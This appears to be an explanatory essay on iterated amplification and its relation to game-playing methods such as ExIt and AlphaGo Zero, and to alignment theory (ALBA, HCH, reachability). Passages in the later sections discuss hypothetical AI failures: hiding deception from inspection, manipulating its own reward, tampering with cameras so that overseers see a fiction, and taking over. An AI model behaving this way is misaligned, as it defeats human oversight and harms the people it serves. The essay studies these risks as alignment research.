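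Christiano and colleagues instead borrowed a technique from Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method that estimates how much reward each action will lead to. Q-learning trains these estimates partly on its own estimates for the next situation, so the training targets change as the network learns. To keep the targets steadier, researchers usually compute them with a separate copy of the network that changes more slowly. In the 2018 experiments, the subquestions likewise went to a copy of X whose weights were averaged over roughly the last 1,000 training batches. A full run lasted 100,000 to 200,000 batches, so the copy lagged only slightly behind X. Early tests suggested that using the copy made training more stable, and it did not slow learning much.

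Christiano and colleagues describe iterated amplification, ExIt and Q-learning as versions of dynamic programming, a technique that solves small problems first, stores the answers in a table, and looks them up when solving larger ones. In these methods, a neural network replaces the table. Unlike a table, a network can answer questions it has never seen, but its stored answers can also be wrong.

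### What the experiments leave open

The most serious of the simplifications listed in the paper is the hand-written decomposer. Christiano and colleagues write that their experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". The experiments also don't show whether a network could learn the messier decompositions that people would produce. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that using a real human would introduce complications, and that it planned to do so in later work.

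The paper's example of a real task is comparing two designs for a public transit system. H might ask X which design is more useful, what each would cost and what could go wrong. X's answers would depend on further subquestions about routes, passengers and construction. The comparison also requires value judgments, such as how to weigh cheaper fares against more reliable service and which risks are acceptable. Christiano and colleagues hope that X would learn these judgments from H along with the rest of the task. None of the five experimental tasks involves a value judgment, so the experiments could not test this.

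All five tasks also have correct answers that a computer can find by other means. This made the experiments easy to run and score, but the method is meant for tasks where nobody has such answers. X learned by imitation in these experiments, whereas Christiano and colleagues suspect that many important applications would train it on a reward learned from $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$. That would bring back the risk that X earns high scores without giving good answers.

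The last simplification is that Christiano and colleagues knew what the decomposer would ask. X has to practise the subquestions as well as the questions that people care about, and this knowledge let them choose a suitable mix. If the program had picked powers between 2 and 63 at random, only about 3% of its questions would have been about second and third powers, on which all the others depend. Instead, it chose one of the five levels first and then a power within it, so each level got a fifth of the questions. For a task like the transit comparison, the designer would have to foresee H's subquestions or collect them as they come up.

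Evans and colleagues also point out that the paper trains a new model for each task, and that each model mostly breaks a problem into smaller problems of the same kind. A useful assistant would have to handle many kinds of subquestion with one model.

Evans and colleagues also doubt that distillation can always succeed. A small network cannot learn to multiply large integers in one step, even when trained on correct answers, and iterated amplification would make the learning harder because the network would train on its own answers. More generally, the number of subquestions can grow exponentially with the size of a problem, and one call to a network can't always reproduce the result of so much work. But they do not think this rules out the method. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, never learned perfect play at chess or Go, yet its network plays impressively by human standards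 even without search. They suggest that a system could use the fast model where it is reliable and go back to asking subquestions where it is not.

As of July 2019, the 2018 paper was still the only one that had implemented iterated amplification, but *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) still lists it among the main techniques for keeping advanced AI systems under control.

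## The view that machine learning would have had the method anyway

If nobody had worried about AI alignment, game researchers would probably still have published ExIt and AlphaGo Zero in 2017. Anyone who wanted to use the same training loop on questions that, unlike games, have no winner could then have started from those papers. If so, researchers could have developed the training scheme without alignment theory. No author seems to have defended this position in full, so anyone making the case has to assemble it from the technical papers and Christiano's own essays.

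### How closely the parts match

The table sets the methods side by side. It includes Q-learning, which reinforcement learning researchers had used for decades before ExIt.

| | Q-learning | ExIt | AlphaGo Zero | Iterated amplification (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast policy | Estimated reward for each action | Apprentice network | Network with outputs $\mathbf{p}$ and $v$ | Model X |
| Amplifier | One real step, then the best estimate from there | Tree search guided by the apprentice | Tree search guided by $\mathbf{p}$ and $v$ | H, or its imitator $H'$, asking X subquestions |
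| Training target | The revised estimate | The search's move, or its visit shares | The search's visit shares and the result of the game | The final answer |
| Source of correctness | Rewards from the environment | Rules and results of games | Rules and results of games | True answers to primitive questions, and H's way of combining answers |
| Fixed point | Estimates that the update leaves alone | A player that its own search can't improve | A player that its own search can't improve | A model that already answers as H would with its help |

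A *fixed point* is a policy that stays the same when the loop amplifies it and trains on the result. Perfect play at Go is a fixed point, since a search guided by a perfect player has nothing to correct. A flawed player can be one too, if the search doesn't look far enough ahead to find its mistakes.

Christiano had already described his loop this way in an appendix to *Capability amplification*, written a year before DeepMind's paper. The appendix starts from a policy $\varnothing$ that outputs nothing. Amplifying it gives $\varnothing^+$, a human working without help from a model. Amplifying again gives a human who can consult $\varnothing^+$, and so on. Every policy in the series is a computation made only of human steps, although the number of steps grows exponentially. Under assumptions he mentions but doesn't spell out, the series converges to a fixed point $\Omega$, which he describes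 as very similar to HCH.

The columns match well except on the source of correctness. Iterated amplification relies on the person for part of what the other methods get from rewards or game results.

Sources disagree somewhat about what to call the training step. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* describes both outputs of DeepMind's network as products of supervised learning, whereas DeepMind says the program learned solely by reinforcement learning. In *fig s shortform*, the LessWrong user fig objects to Christiano's wording, especially to a sentence that begins "Once we have these two functions". That sentence suggests that training ends before the search starts, but AlphaGo Zero has both functions from its first random game and searches throughout training. Both labels are defensible, because each update fits the network to recorded targets, as in supervised learning, but the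 targets come from the program's own play and improve as it improves. The same is true of X, so neither label distinguishes the two loops.

### The parallel with dynamic programming

Christiano and colleagues give the most useful argument for the view that iterated amplification was nothing new. They class it, along with ExIt and Q-learning, as dynamic programming with neural networks in place of tables, and they compare ExIt with the Bellman update, the rule Q-learning uses to revise its estimates.

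Finding the shortest routes on a map is a simple example of dynamic programming. Suppose a railway station has a 2 km road to village A and a 9 km road to village B. A 3 km road joins A and B, and a 1 km road joins B to village C. To find the shortest distance from each village to the station, we start a table with 0 for the station and "unknown" for the villages. In each round, for every village, we add the length of the road to each neighbour to that neighbour's current entry, and keep the smallest total.

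| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 9 | unknown |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 6 |

In round 2, C's entry is 10, which is too long, because it is computed from B's old entry. Round 3 corrects it using B's improved entry. Nothing changes after round 3, so the table has reached its fixed point.

All the methods fit one formula:

$$f_{n+1}(x) = T(x, f_n).$$

Here $f_n(x)$ is the current answer to question $x$, and $T$ is a procedure that works out a better answer to $x$ by looking up the current answers to other questions. On the map, $T$ is "add the road and take the smallest". In Q-learning, the question is how much reward to expect from action $a$ in situation $s$, and the training target is

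$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward that the action brings, $s'$ is the situation it leads to, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. This is the Bellman update, named after Richard Bellman, who developed dynamic programming in the 1950s. If the reward for taking a road is minus its length and $\gamma$ is 1, the update gives the rule for the villages.

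ExIt replaces the single step ahead with a tree search, which consults the network about many later positions. Iterated amplification replaces it with a person:

$$X_{n+1}(Q) = H\big(Q, X_n(Q_1), \dots, X_n(Q_k)\big).$$

*Capability amplification* gives an example with ordinary questions. A system can't answer whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. A person asks it how much of each will dissolve in a litre, gets the answers 360 grams and 2 kilograms, and concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble. If the system trains on that conclusion, it can answer the original question directly next time, and the person can use that answer as one step in answering a harder question.

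Christiano wrote a small program implementing his ALBA scheme, including a version that uses a real lookup table. The program's undated description, *alba* by paulfchristiano, lists a "very simple" learning algorithm called the memoizer, which stores what the amplified agent did in each situation and calls that agent again in any new one. Christiano says this version will run, "but good luck getting it to do anything". A lookup table can't answer a question that isn't stored in it, and open-ended conversation consists almost entirely of such questions.

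The main version of the program requires a learner that can generalize, but it has only stand-ins for one. According to the description, Christiano's scheme won't work until someone replaces them with an actual algorithm for imitation and reinforcement learning, which he expected machine learning to supply. This is good evidence for the view that alignment theory was dispensable, because the missing part included most of what makes the loop work in practice.

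The parallel with dynamic programming is less exact when it comes to fixed points. With a table and a discount $\gamma$ below 1, the Bellman update has exactly one fixed point, so Q-learning can settle on only one set of estimates. Iterated amplification isn't guaranteed to have only one. If H answered every question by asking X the same question and repeating the answer, any X would be a fixed point, including one that answered everything wrongly. This can't happen in the permutation task, because each question leads only to easier ones. The shortest-path decomposer does ask X the same question again, so it has to compare the reply with a second candidate to make progress.

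### Older versions of the loop

Going by the dates in 2016 and 2017, Christiano's sketch came before both game papers but well after some older work in machine learning.

In 1959 Arthur Samuel of IBM described a checkers program that scored each position by a weighted sum of features, such as the difference in the number of pieces. The program amplified this scoring by searching a few moves ahead to get a second score for the position. It then distilled the result of the search by adjusting its weights to bring the first score closer to the second.

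Samuel didn't train the scores on who won. In their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto point out that such a program could become self-consistent but useless. If it gave every position the same score, searching ahead would find the same score everywhere, and nothing would need adjusting. Samuel tried to prevent this by holding constant the weight given to the difference in pieces. So one of the earliest learning programs already had the problem of training on its own judgments. His remedy depended on checkers, where having more pieces is a good sign that a player is winning.

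By 2003 machine learning had the whole loop in a form close to ExIt. Michail Lagoudakis and Ronald Parr published a method that year which works as follows:

1. The program samples situations from the task.
2. In each situation, it tries every available action several times in simulation, following the current policy after the first step, and notes which action does best on average.
3. A classifier, a program that learns to assign labels, trains to name the best action for each situation.
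4. The classifier becomes the new policy, and the program repeats the process.

They applied it to balancing a pendulum and riding a simulated bicycle. Alan Fern, Sungwook Yoon and Robert Givan published a similar method at about the same time, for planning problems such as stacking blocks. The second step amplifies the policy and the third distills the result. The amplifier is much weaker than a tree search because it compares only the first actions, and the classifiers of the time were much weaker than deep networks. But the method contained the complete loop about thirteen years before ALBA.

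The game researchers acknowledged this ancestry. Silver and colleagues describe the 2003 work as a precursor of the way AlphaGo Zero trains its move probabilities. Anthony and colleagues note that ExIt becomes a version of policy iteration if the expert is a plain Monte Carlo search, which plays out each candidate move without building a tree.

Work on imitation learning supplied other parts of the method. DAgger, from 2011, showed how to train an apprentice on the situations its own actions lead to. In 2014 Xiaoxiao Guo and colleagues trained a network on the moves of a tree search in Atari games, but did not use the network to strengthen the search. A year later Kai-Wei Chang and colleagues tried to surpass an imperfect teacher. They used simulations to estimate how well each action would turn out, and from the second round on, the simulations followed a mixture of the apprentice and the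 original teacher. Anthony and colleagues classify this approach as a blend of policy iteration and imitation, and say that, unlike ExIt, it cannot improve the teacher.

The word "distillation" came from machine learning as well. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean used it for training a small network to match the output probabilities of a teacher, which could be a large network or a group of networks. They found that the teacher's full set of probabilities is more informative than its top choice. ExIt's tree-policy targets apply the same idea with a search as the teacher.

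The original AlphaGo was published in January 2016. To get from there to ExIt or AlphaGo Zero, researchers had to use the search in training as well as in play. Two groups did so within sixteen months, which suggests that the step was obvious to try once AlphaGo existed.

Neither the ExIt group nor the AlphaGo Zero group needed a theory of alignment to develop the method. Apart from two references to psychology, the ExIt paper cites only technical work, including a paper on programs that parse sentences. Silver and colleagues likewise place AlphaGo Zero in the history of reinforcement learning and game programs.

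### Did AlphaGo Zero change Christiano's proposal?

In his February 2016 essay on ALBA, Christiano proposed training each new agent by reinforcement learning, on a reward learned from the amplified version of the previous agent. His October 2017 post on AlphaGo Zero described a simpler scheme, which trains one function, the weak policy A, "to predict what the agent will eventually decide to do in a given situation". AlphaGo Zero trains $\mathbf{p}$ the same way. This change does not by itself show that alignment theory had the wrong training step until the Go researchers supplied a better one.

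Christiano's writings in between, and even before ALBA, don't support this. When he defined HCH in January 2016, he listed several versions that someone could build. One was a predictor's guess at what a human would say after consulting that same predictor, which is the same scheme as that of October 2017. Another was an agent that maximizes the evaluation of a human who can consult the agent. He thought the second could probably make full use of the underlying learning algorithm, but the first probably could not. So he had both training targets, and a reason for choosing reward, before ALBA and AlphaGo Zero.

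He explained the trouble with imitation later that year, using the example of an expert who builds a tower of blocks quickly and has it stay up 99% of the time. A clumsier learner that copies the expert's speed will knock the tower over every time. It would do better to work slowly, but it never sees the expert do so. A reward for a standing tower would let the learner find the slower method. ExIt's apprentice has a similar problem with moves that it can't follow up as well as the search can, but the apprentice guides the search that produces its targets, so the gap between the two is smaller.

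In March 2017 Christiano still described the loop as a combination of learned rewards and amplification. He also proposed collapsing the series of agents into a single one, which would train continuously while helping to define its own reward. This brought his design closer to AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced seven months later. He warned that the agent might manipulate the reward so that it rewarded further manipulation. One of his remedies was to occasionally consult an older version of the agent, a trick he said people sometimes used to stabilize self-play. He also wrote that he had recently made a practical implementation his priority.

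AlphaGo Zero probably affected how Christiano explained the method. His post about it describes both $\mathbf{p}$ and A as chasing a "moving target", and a year later he and his colleagues used the phrase for X. AlphaGo Zero may also have persuaded him to begin with the simplest version of the method. But in 2018 he and his co-authors still expected to use reward in many applications.

Christiano's larger borrowing from machine learning was deliberate. He wanted an aligned version of whatever training methods other developers were using, with little overhead, since developers might otherwise prefer the unaligned version. In March 2017 he said he would be happy with an overhead of about 20%. Half would come from learning a reward and making the agent robust, and half from consulting the amplified overseer once for every 10,000 calls to the agent, with each consultation using 1,000 times the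 resources of a call. A scheme with this aim has to borrow its learning algorithm, and it would have failed by his standard if it had needed a new one.

### What a second inventor can prove

The argument from multiple discovery has a long history outside AI. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), the sociologist Robert Merton argued that independent duplication is the normal pattern in science, because once a field has the necessary knowledge and tools, several people can take the next step, and if one doesn't, another will. He suspected that many discoveries made by one person would also have been made by others if the first publication had not stopped them. Critics have objected that this makes the thesis very hard to refute, because a lone discovery counts in its favour almost as much as a duplicated one.

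For board games, the conclusion that machine learning would have had the loop anyway hardly depends on Merton's argument. Both groups built on AlphaGo, which makes them weaker evidence of inevitability than if they had nothing in common. But AlphaGo was itself a product of machine learning, so its influence is no reason to credit alignment theory with the result.

The parallel invention gives limited support to the claim that machine learning would have had iterated amplification anyway. It shows that people could reach the part both methods share, which includes the fast policy, the slower process built from it, the training of one on the other, and the idea of a fixed point. Iterated amplification also has a human as the amplifier, a second network that learns to imitate the human, and a training signal for questions that have no outside measure of success. ExIt and AlphaGo Zero have none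 of these, so they are no evidence that game researchers would have added them.

These additions may be small, and someone might have made them as soon as there was a use for them, but that is a separate prediction that the record in games can't confirm. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton compared lists of multiple discoveries with a simple model in which discoveries occur at random, and found that the model fits the counts well. In that model, an idea with an average of one expected discovery has a chance of $e^{-1}$, or about 37%, of never being discovered. With two expected discoveries, the chance is still about 14%. The expected number was presumably higher for the bare loop, which has had several versions since 2003. The version with a human amplifier has only one recorded inventor so far, and the Go papers don't count as further inventions of it.

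The overlap also doesn't show whether the loop keeps a system aligned. AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, observes that people often don't distinguish alignment from capability in a Go program, and measure its success on a single scale. (IDA, or iterated distillation and amplification, is another name for Christiano's method.) A Go program that wins more is both more capable and closer to what its makers want. Researchers who improved such programs therefore had no occasion to find out whether repeated training can make a system more capable without keeping it aligned, or how to prevent that.

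The economist Don Patinkin suggested a stricter test in *Multiple Discoveries and the "Central Message"* (1983). He argued that two people have made the same discovery only if it was the central message of both their works, not a passing remark in one of them. By this test, ExIt and AlphaGo Zero are the same discovery, since both papers are about using search to train a stronger player. *Capability amplification* is mainly about how to specify what a powerful system should do without writing down its goal. Christiano listed "pick the winning move" among the simple goals he didn't want such systems to pursue. He proposed to define a step that makes a policy better instead of defining what a good policy is.

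## The view that alignment theory addressed a different problem

Expert iteration needs a score to maximize. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Evan Hubinger start from tasks that have no usable score. People training an AI to advise a government, for example, can't write a formula for good advice or wait decades to train on its consequences. According to this view, the game researchers learned how to improve something a program could already measure, while alignment theorists asked how to make a system more capable when the only information about the goal comes from people, whose judgment may be worse than the system's.

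### What takes the place of a score

Christiano's *Capability amplification* rejects the obvious ways of telling a powerful system what to do. A system that only imitates people can't exceed their abilities, and one that takes whatever actions look good to people is limited by their judgment. A simple goal leaves too much out. One of his examples is minimizing the probability that a bridge falls down, but a planner with that goal might close the bridge to traffic. He thought the most plausible alternative to amplification was inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behaviour. But he expected it to leave hard philosophical problems unsolved and to need something like amplification in practice.

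Cotra, who summarized iterated amplification in a guest post on Christiano's blog, describes a trade-off between two kinds of training. Rewarding a system for the eventual consequences of its actions lets it find strategies that no person would think of, including ones that satisfy the reward but harm the people who set it. Training a system to copy an expert, or rating each step it takes, keeps it close to familiar human behaviour but prevents it from doing much more than a human can.

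Amplification is supposed to avoid this trade-off. In Cotra's example, a person trains a model to do a personal assistant's work as she would do it. One copy of the model then plans a client's meetings while another balances his budget, and she combines their results. Each round of training only reproduces existing behaviour, and the added capability comes from how she combines the copies.

In iterated amplification, a person answers questions with help from copies of the model, and nobody writes the goal down. If someone asks her how to keep a bridge standing, she also asks the copies how long each repair would stop traffic, because she knows what a bridge is for. A model trained on her answers can learn to take traffic into account too.

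### Where the idea came from

Christiano's *My research methodology* (2021) lists, in order, the ideas that led him to his approach. He began with *indirect normativity*, which defines a goal by a process instead of describing it directly. For example, the goal might be whatever a person would conclude after thinking for a very long time in good conditions. This gave him a formal definition of what an AI should aim for, but nobody can run such a process to train a model.

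He then turned to judging actions instead of outcomes. An *approval-directed agent* takes the action that its overseer would rate highest if she considered it carefully, so she doesn't have to define a good future. But she can't reliably rate an action that is cleverer than anything she understands. He therefore proposed giving her AI assistants, whose help could in principle make her judgments better than any unaided human's. The assistants can be copies of the agent she is training, which makes the process a loop.

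These ideas all address questions about goals, not search. This is good evidence that Christiano reached the loop by a different route from the game researchers, even if he later borrowed from them.

### Fixed points and the choice of amplifier

Christiano's main theoretical claim about DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero is that the amplifier, the step that improves the policy, determines what the training loop converges to. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, he contrasts ordinary reinforcement learners, which need a reward function, with AlphaGo Zero, which applies an improvement step and converges towards a fixed point of that step. If someone could find a step that makes a policy smarter and keeps it aligned, the same algorithm should produce a policy that is very capable and aligned.

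The contrast is a little too sharp, since AlphaGo Zero's search evaluates positions using estimates learned from wins and losses, which are a reward. This doesn't affect the argument, which only requires that repeated training bring the policy closer to what the amplifier would do.

This is also why tree search won't work as the amplifier outside games. Christiano says that using it to achieve a simple goal in the real world wouldn't preserve alignment. When a reader asked how he knew, another explained that the search maximizes whatever function it is given, so any flaw in that function does more harm as the search gets stronger. If the function counts only whether the bridge stands, a deeper search is more likely to find that closing the bridge helps. Training then teaches the network to propose closing it before any search, and the next search starts from that proposal.

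Christiano's alternative amplifier is to let the policy "think longer", which he says might work, but only if the first policy is already close to aligned and in some sense wants to be. For example, someone who cares about the people using a bridge will probably still care after another hour of thought, and will have noticed more of what those people need.

### HCH, the limit of the loop

If the model learns by imitation, the fixed point is HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". Its definition refers to itself:

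$$\text{HCH}(Q) = H(Q, \text{HCH}).$$

A human answers question $Q$ and may ask HCH further questions. Each of these questions goes to another human, who can do the same.

Suppose each person may consult two copies of the current model, and the first model outputs nothing. After one round of perfect imitation, the model does the work of one person. After two rounds, it does the work of three, a person and two assistants. After $n$ rounds, it does the work of $2^n - 1$ people, which is more than a million after 20 rounds. HCH is the limit as $n$ goes to infinity. Hubinger points out that a model would need unlimited data, network size and training time to reach it.

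He uses HCH to separate two questions. *Outer alignment* is the question of whether we would like a model that did what its training objective rewards. *Inner alignment* is whether training produces a model that is trying to do that. For a Go program, outer alignment is easy, because its makers want it to win. For iterated amplification by imitation, outer alignment depends on whether HCH is aligned.

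Hubinger argues that HCH could be aligned because it consists entirely of humans and its designers can decide what those humans do. He hopes that all the pressure towards any particular answer therefore comes from people's intentions. He admits that people in the tree could carry out a harmful policy by accident or on purpose. HCH might also be less capable than people hope, because a tree of people splitting up questions may be unable to reproduce sudden insight.

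Even a perfect HCH wouldn't solve inner alignment, since a network could imitate HCH during training and pursue something else afterwards. Hubinger therefore considers having a human with access to the previous version of the target model inspect each new version for deception, using tools that partly reveal how the network works. This overseer is at least as strong as any system the model has learned to imitate. But the model could still become stronger than its overseer by finding a more compact way to do the same work, and hiding a deception may be easier than detecting one. ExIt needs no such inspection, because an apprentice that played badly would lose games.

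### The induction behind ALBA

Christiano's February 2016 essay on ALBA argues by induction that the system stays aligned. Mathematicians use induction to prove a statement for every whole number. They prove it for the first number, then prove that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next.

Call the person $B_0$. She trains a fast agent, $A_1$. Many copies of $A_1$ working together for a long time form a slower and stronger system, $B_1$, which trains $A_2$, and so on. The argument needs two lemmas:

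- **Oversight:** if the overseer $B_{n-1}$ is aligned, then the agent $A_n$ that it trains is aligned.
- **Bootstrapping:** if the agent $A_n$ is aligned, then the system $B_n$ built from copies of it is aligned.

The person is aligned with herself. The oversight lemma extends this to $A_1$, the bootstrapping lemma extends it to $B_1$, and repeating the two steps covers every later agent. The papers on ExIt and AlphaGo Zero contain no argument like this, because game researchers can measure a program's strength by playing matches. Christiano had no such test for alignment, so he needed a reason to expect in advance that the agents would be aligned.

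Each lemma assumes a solution to a hard problem. The oversight lemma assumes that the training method finds a reward that reflects what the overseer wants, and that the agent does not become harmful in situations unlike its training, though it may become incompetent. The bootstrapping lemma assumes that the copies do not acquire new aims when they work together.

When Christiano restated the argument in March 2017, he added that small risks could grow. Suppose one call to $A_1$ has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer, $B_1$ makes 100 calls, and one harmful answer spoils the result. $B_1$ then fails in about one in 10,000 runs. If $A_2$ copies that failure rate, $B_2$ fails in about one in 100 runs, and $B_3$ fails in about 63% of runs. Christiano's remedy was to require the amplification step to reduce the failure rate as well as preserve alignment.

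He also argued that the agents would eventually be as capable as the underlying learning algorithm allows. This argument makes three assumptions:

1. For every level of capability below the maximum, amplification can take some agent from below that level to above it.
2. A more capable agent always amplifies into a more capable system.
3. A trained agent is at least as capable as its overseer or the learning algorithm, whichever is weaker.

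Suppose the agents stopped improving at some ceiling below the limit of the learning algorithm. By the first assumption, amplifying some agent below the ceiling would produce a system above it. The series would eventually include an agent at least as capable as that one, so by the second assumption its amplified version would also pass the ceiling. By the third, the next agent would learn to pass it too, so it can't have been a ceiling. Christiano warned that this argument treats "capability" as neater than it really is. He also said that nobody had formalized either claim, and that fully formalizing them might be impossible.

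### What the overseer misses

Christiano considers the oversight lemma the weakest step because the trained agent may notice considerations that its overseer missed. The overseer then bases its approval on less information than the agent has.

*My research methodology* turns this worry into a detailed story about how iterated amplification could fail:

1. An AI watches a great many videos and searches through possible models of the physical world until it finds one that predicts them well.
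2. The model also predicts things the cameras don't show, such as what code a computer is running. These predictions are valuable, and nothing else supplies them.
3. The search that found the model was far too large for the AI to repeat while answering a question, so no one can divide the work among assistants.
4. The overseers can refuse to use the model, and lose to competitors who use a similar one. Or they can use it, and risk approving a plan in which computers outside the cameras' view tamper with the cameras and show everyone a pleasant fiction.

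The assistants don't help in this story, because the overseers' questions can't bring out what the model has learned about events off camera. Christiano didn't claim that this would happen, but his method was to reject any training scheme for which he could tell a plausible story of disaster, and this story was plausible enough. The story has no equivalent in Go, where both players see the whole board and the rules decide the result even if nobody understands the winning plan.

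### Armstrong's objection

The induction assumes that "aligned" means the same thing for a weak agent and a strong one. Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, denies this in *ALBA: can you be "aligned" at increased "capacity"?* He thinks ALBA is good in practice, but doesn't think alignment has a meaning separate from capacity.

Armstrong imagines a reward function $r$ that matches human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances and in a few unusual ones that people have thought of. A person trains $A_1$ on a reward close to $r$, and each later overseer trains the next agent on a reward still closer to it. The agents become more powerful without any agent's goal changing, until some agent $A_n$ can take over. Its overseer fully agrees to this, since they have the same objective. $A_n$ then pushes the world into circumstances that nobody considered, where maximizing $r$ is probably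 disastrous.

In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast, Christiano defined alignment only by what a system is trying to do, not by how capable it is. By that standard, $A_1$ was never aligned, because it was trying to maximize $r$, and people want $r$ only in ordinary circumstances. An aligned agent would stop and ask when the circumstances became strange. Armstrong partly accepts this reading, saying that the agents went wrong at $A_1$ in one sense and at the human in another.

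The definition gives the word a meaning but doesn't help anyone check the first step of the induction. A weak agent that maximizes $r$ would behave the same as one that tries to do what people want in every situation it can reach. An overseer who only watches the agent's behaviour couldn't tell which kind it is. She would have to test it on invented extreme cases or look inside it. In Armstrong's story, the people are unimaginative and don't look for such cases, so the story is as much an argument for extensive testing as against the induction.

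### Which policies amplification can reach

In *Capability amplification*, Christiano also tried to describe the limits of the method. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the policies that we can run efficiently, such as all ten-layer neural networks, and let $A^+$ be the amplified version of $A$. Write $A \succeq B$ if we would be at least as happy with $A$ as with $B$ in any situation that might arise in practice. Policy $C$ is *reachable* from $A$ if either

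- $A^+ \succeq C$, or
- some policy $B$ in $\mathcal{A}$ is reachable from $A$, and $C$ is reachable from $B$.

The definition allows for imperfect distillation, because the next policy in the chain can be worse than the amplified system it learned from. Ideally every policy in $\mathcal{A}$ would be reachable from the policy that outputs nothing.

An *obstruction* shows that this is impossible. It divides $\mathcal{A}$ into a lower and an upper part, so that no policy in the lower part can be amplified into one as good as any policy in the upper part. Christiano wanted researchers to look both for better amplification methods and for obstructions that defeat them.

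Christiano's example of an obstruction is a person whose brain stores a random function of bit strings. She hears a string at one bit per second and can then say the function's value for it. If each session of amplification lasts a day, she can hear at most 86,400 bits. Adding helpers doesn't help, because all they know about the function comes from sessions of the same length. No number of rounds will produce the value for a string of 86,401 bits. Christiano says this doesn't matter if the bits are only noise, but it would matter if they contained knowledge about how to make accurate predictions.

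A more realistic case is a group writing a textbook on general relativity, where each person works for one day and has never learned calculus. Nobody can learn the theory in a day, so the group has to write correct sentences about it without any member understanding it, which Christiano thought sounded hard.

He was less worried that a day is too short to find out what someone values. An agent that understood little about human values could still know that people don't want anything terrible to happen, that they want to stay in control of the agent, and that it shouldn't fall behind its competitors. It could learn the details later. One reader objected that an agent with a poor idea of what counts as terrible could do great damage before it learned more, because computers think so much faster than people.

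Readers also found weaknesses in the definitions. Rohin Shah pointed out that Christiano's restatement of reachability, in which each policy is "no better than" the amplified version of the one before, isn't equivalent to the original. Two policies can each be better in different situations, so that neither is better overall, and the restatement would let the chain of policies jump from one to the other. Chris Leong observed that the worse of two policies may amplify into the better system, and that the definition doesn't specify which to pick. Shah's problem needs only a change of wording, but Leong's is more serious because a training process has to choose.

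### What safe distillation would cost

An aligned system also has to compete with unaligned ones. Hubinger asks whether a leading team could complete the training without losing its lead, and whether the finished system could do the jobs people want advanced AI for.

LessWrong users Ofer and Wei Dai discussed this in the comments on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*. Ofer thought making distillation safe was the hardest part of the scheme, and doubted that a safe version could compete with systems built by developers who don't care about safety. Those developers can search through any networks and training methods, while a safe version can use only those that people have reason to trust.

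Ofer supposed that OpenAI would need $X$ years to build a generally capable agent as fast as it could, and estimated how long it would need to build an aligned one by iterated amplification. He gave a 3% chance that this would take at most $1.2X$ years, 5% for at most $2X$, 30% for at most $10X$ and 60% for at most $100X$, which leaves a 40% chance that it would take longer than $100X$ years or never succeed. He assumed that distillation would use only supervised learning and whatever was needed to make it safe, and said he knew of no strong evidence either way.

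Wei Dai held a similar view, reasoning that in general, aiming for efficiency alone achieves more efficiency than aiming for both efficiency and safety. He wondered whether he should defer to Christiano, whose optimism rested on more detailed intuitions. He also doubted that early research would settle the matter in time, because people could blame slow progress on the approach, the researchers or the timing, and the optimists would stay optimistic. Ofer concluded that the scheme would probably need help from government policy. Christiano put the chance that "we'd be fine without any kind of coordination" at about 50%, and Wei Dai asked which risks that figure included and what counted as fine.

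All of these figures are guesses, and they measure different things. But the disagreement is about something the game researchers never had to consider, because they wanted the strongest program they could train and had no reason to accept a weaker one.

*Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda* raises another doubt about whether ALBA could compete, because it could at best match systems that get their abilities from learning. If a rival used hand-written search or logic, or evolved a system in one large simulated world, ALBA would have no aligned equivalent. AlphaGo Zero's tree search is hand-written, so ALBA could not match that part of it. Christiano agreed that learning was only one source of AI's power, but he thought it was the dominant source and posed much harder safety problems than the others. He expected that systems that plan extensively would need separate work.

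### An informal theory

Some alignment researchers, especially at MIRI, were developing a formal theory of idealized agents. They studied decision theory and *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about facts that an agent could work out but hasn't yet. Christiano's argument took little from this work. It consists of an induction with undefined terms, an analogy with AlphaGo Zero, and stories about what could go wrong. Its most mathematical part, reachability, rests on a preference ordering that nobody can compute.

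*Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda* mainly argues that proving anything about amplification would require modeling a human as an agent with limited computing power, and that no existing model implied a scheme like HCH would work. That left only plausibility arguments, which are hard to build on because people who find a claim plausible can seldom explain in detail why it would be true. *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* makes the related complaint that no concrete version of the scheme seems to satisfy all its requirements at once.

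Christiano replied that he hoped for an argument from plausible empirical assumptions, each supported by very good evidence. He didn't expect a formal proof, and he thought researchers could construct the argument without a full theory of limited reasoners.

Another commenter asked how anyone could become confident in such a scheme. One way would be to define good reasoning exactly and show that the system follows the definition. Another would be to show that its conclusions match those of a group of people thinking in ideal conditions. The commenter thought neither was likely for a system containing a network that nobody understands.

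Christiano answered that an aligned AI has to be competent and leave people in control while they reflect, but it doesn't have to reach the conclusions they would reach on reflection. As an analogy, he said that if he had watched a less capable engineer build a toaster, and it made toast, he would use it without a philosophical theory of toaster design. The commenter replied that a toaster doesn't influence how its owner reasons, whereas a learned imitation of a human would be part of the reasoning.

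This answer sets a weaker standard than HCH seemed to offer. It also makes the argument harder to test, because "leaves people in control" needs a definition as much as "aligned" does.

### How Christiano has judged the approach since

In 2021, Christiano said his optimism may have peaked while he was writing the ALBA essay, and that by the time he finished it he could already see how the scheme might fail. In March 2017 he still gave the basic strategy "perhaps as high as 50%" odds of eventually training safe agents as good as the best that reinforcement learning could produce. Until the middle of that year, he thought it might work without many big changes. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* later described him as relatively optimistic about iterated amplification, and as caring more than MIRI did about matching the performance of unaligned systems.

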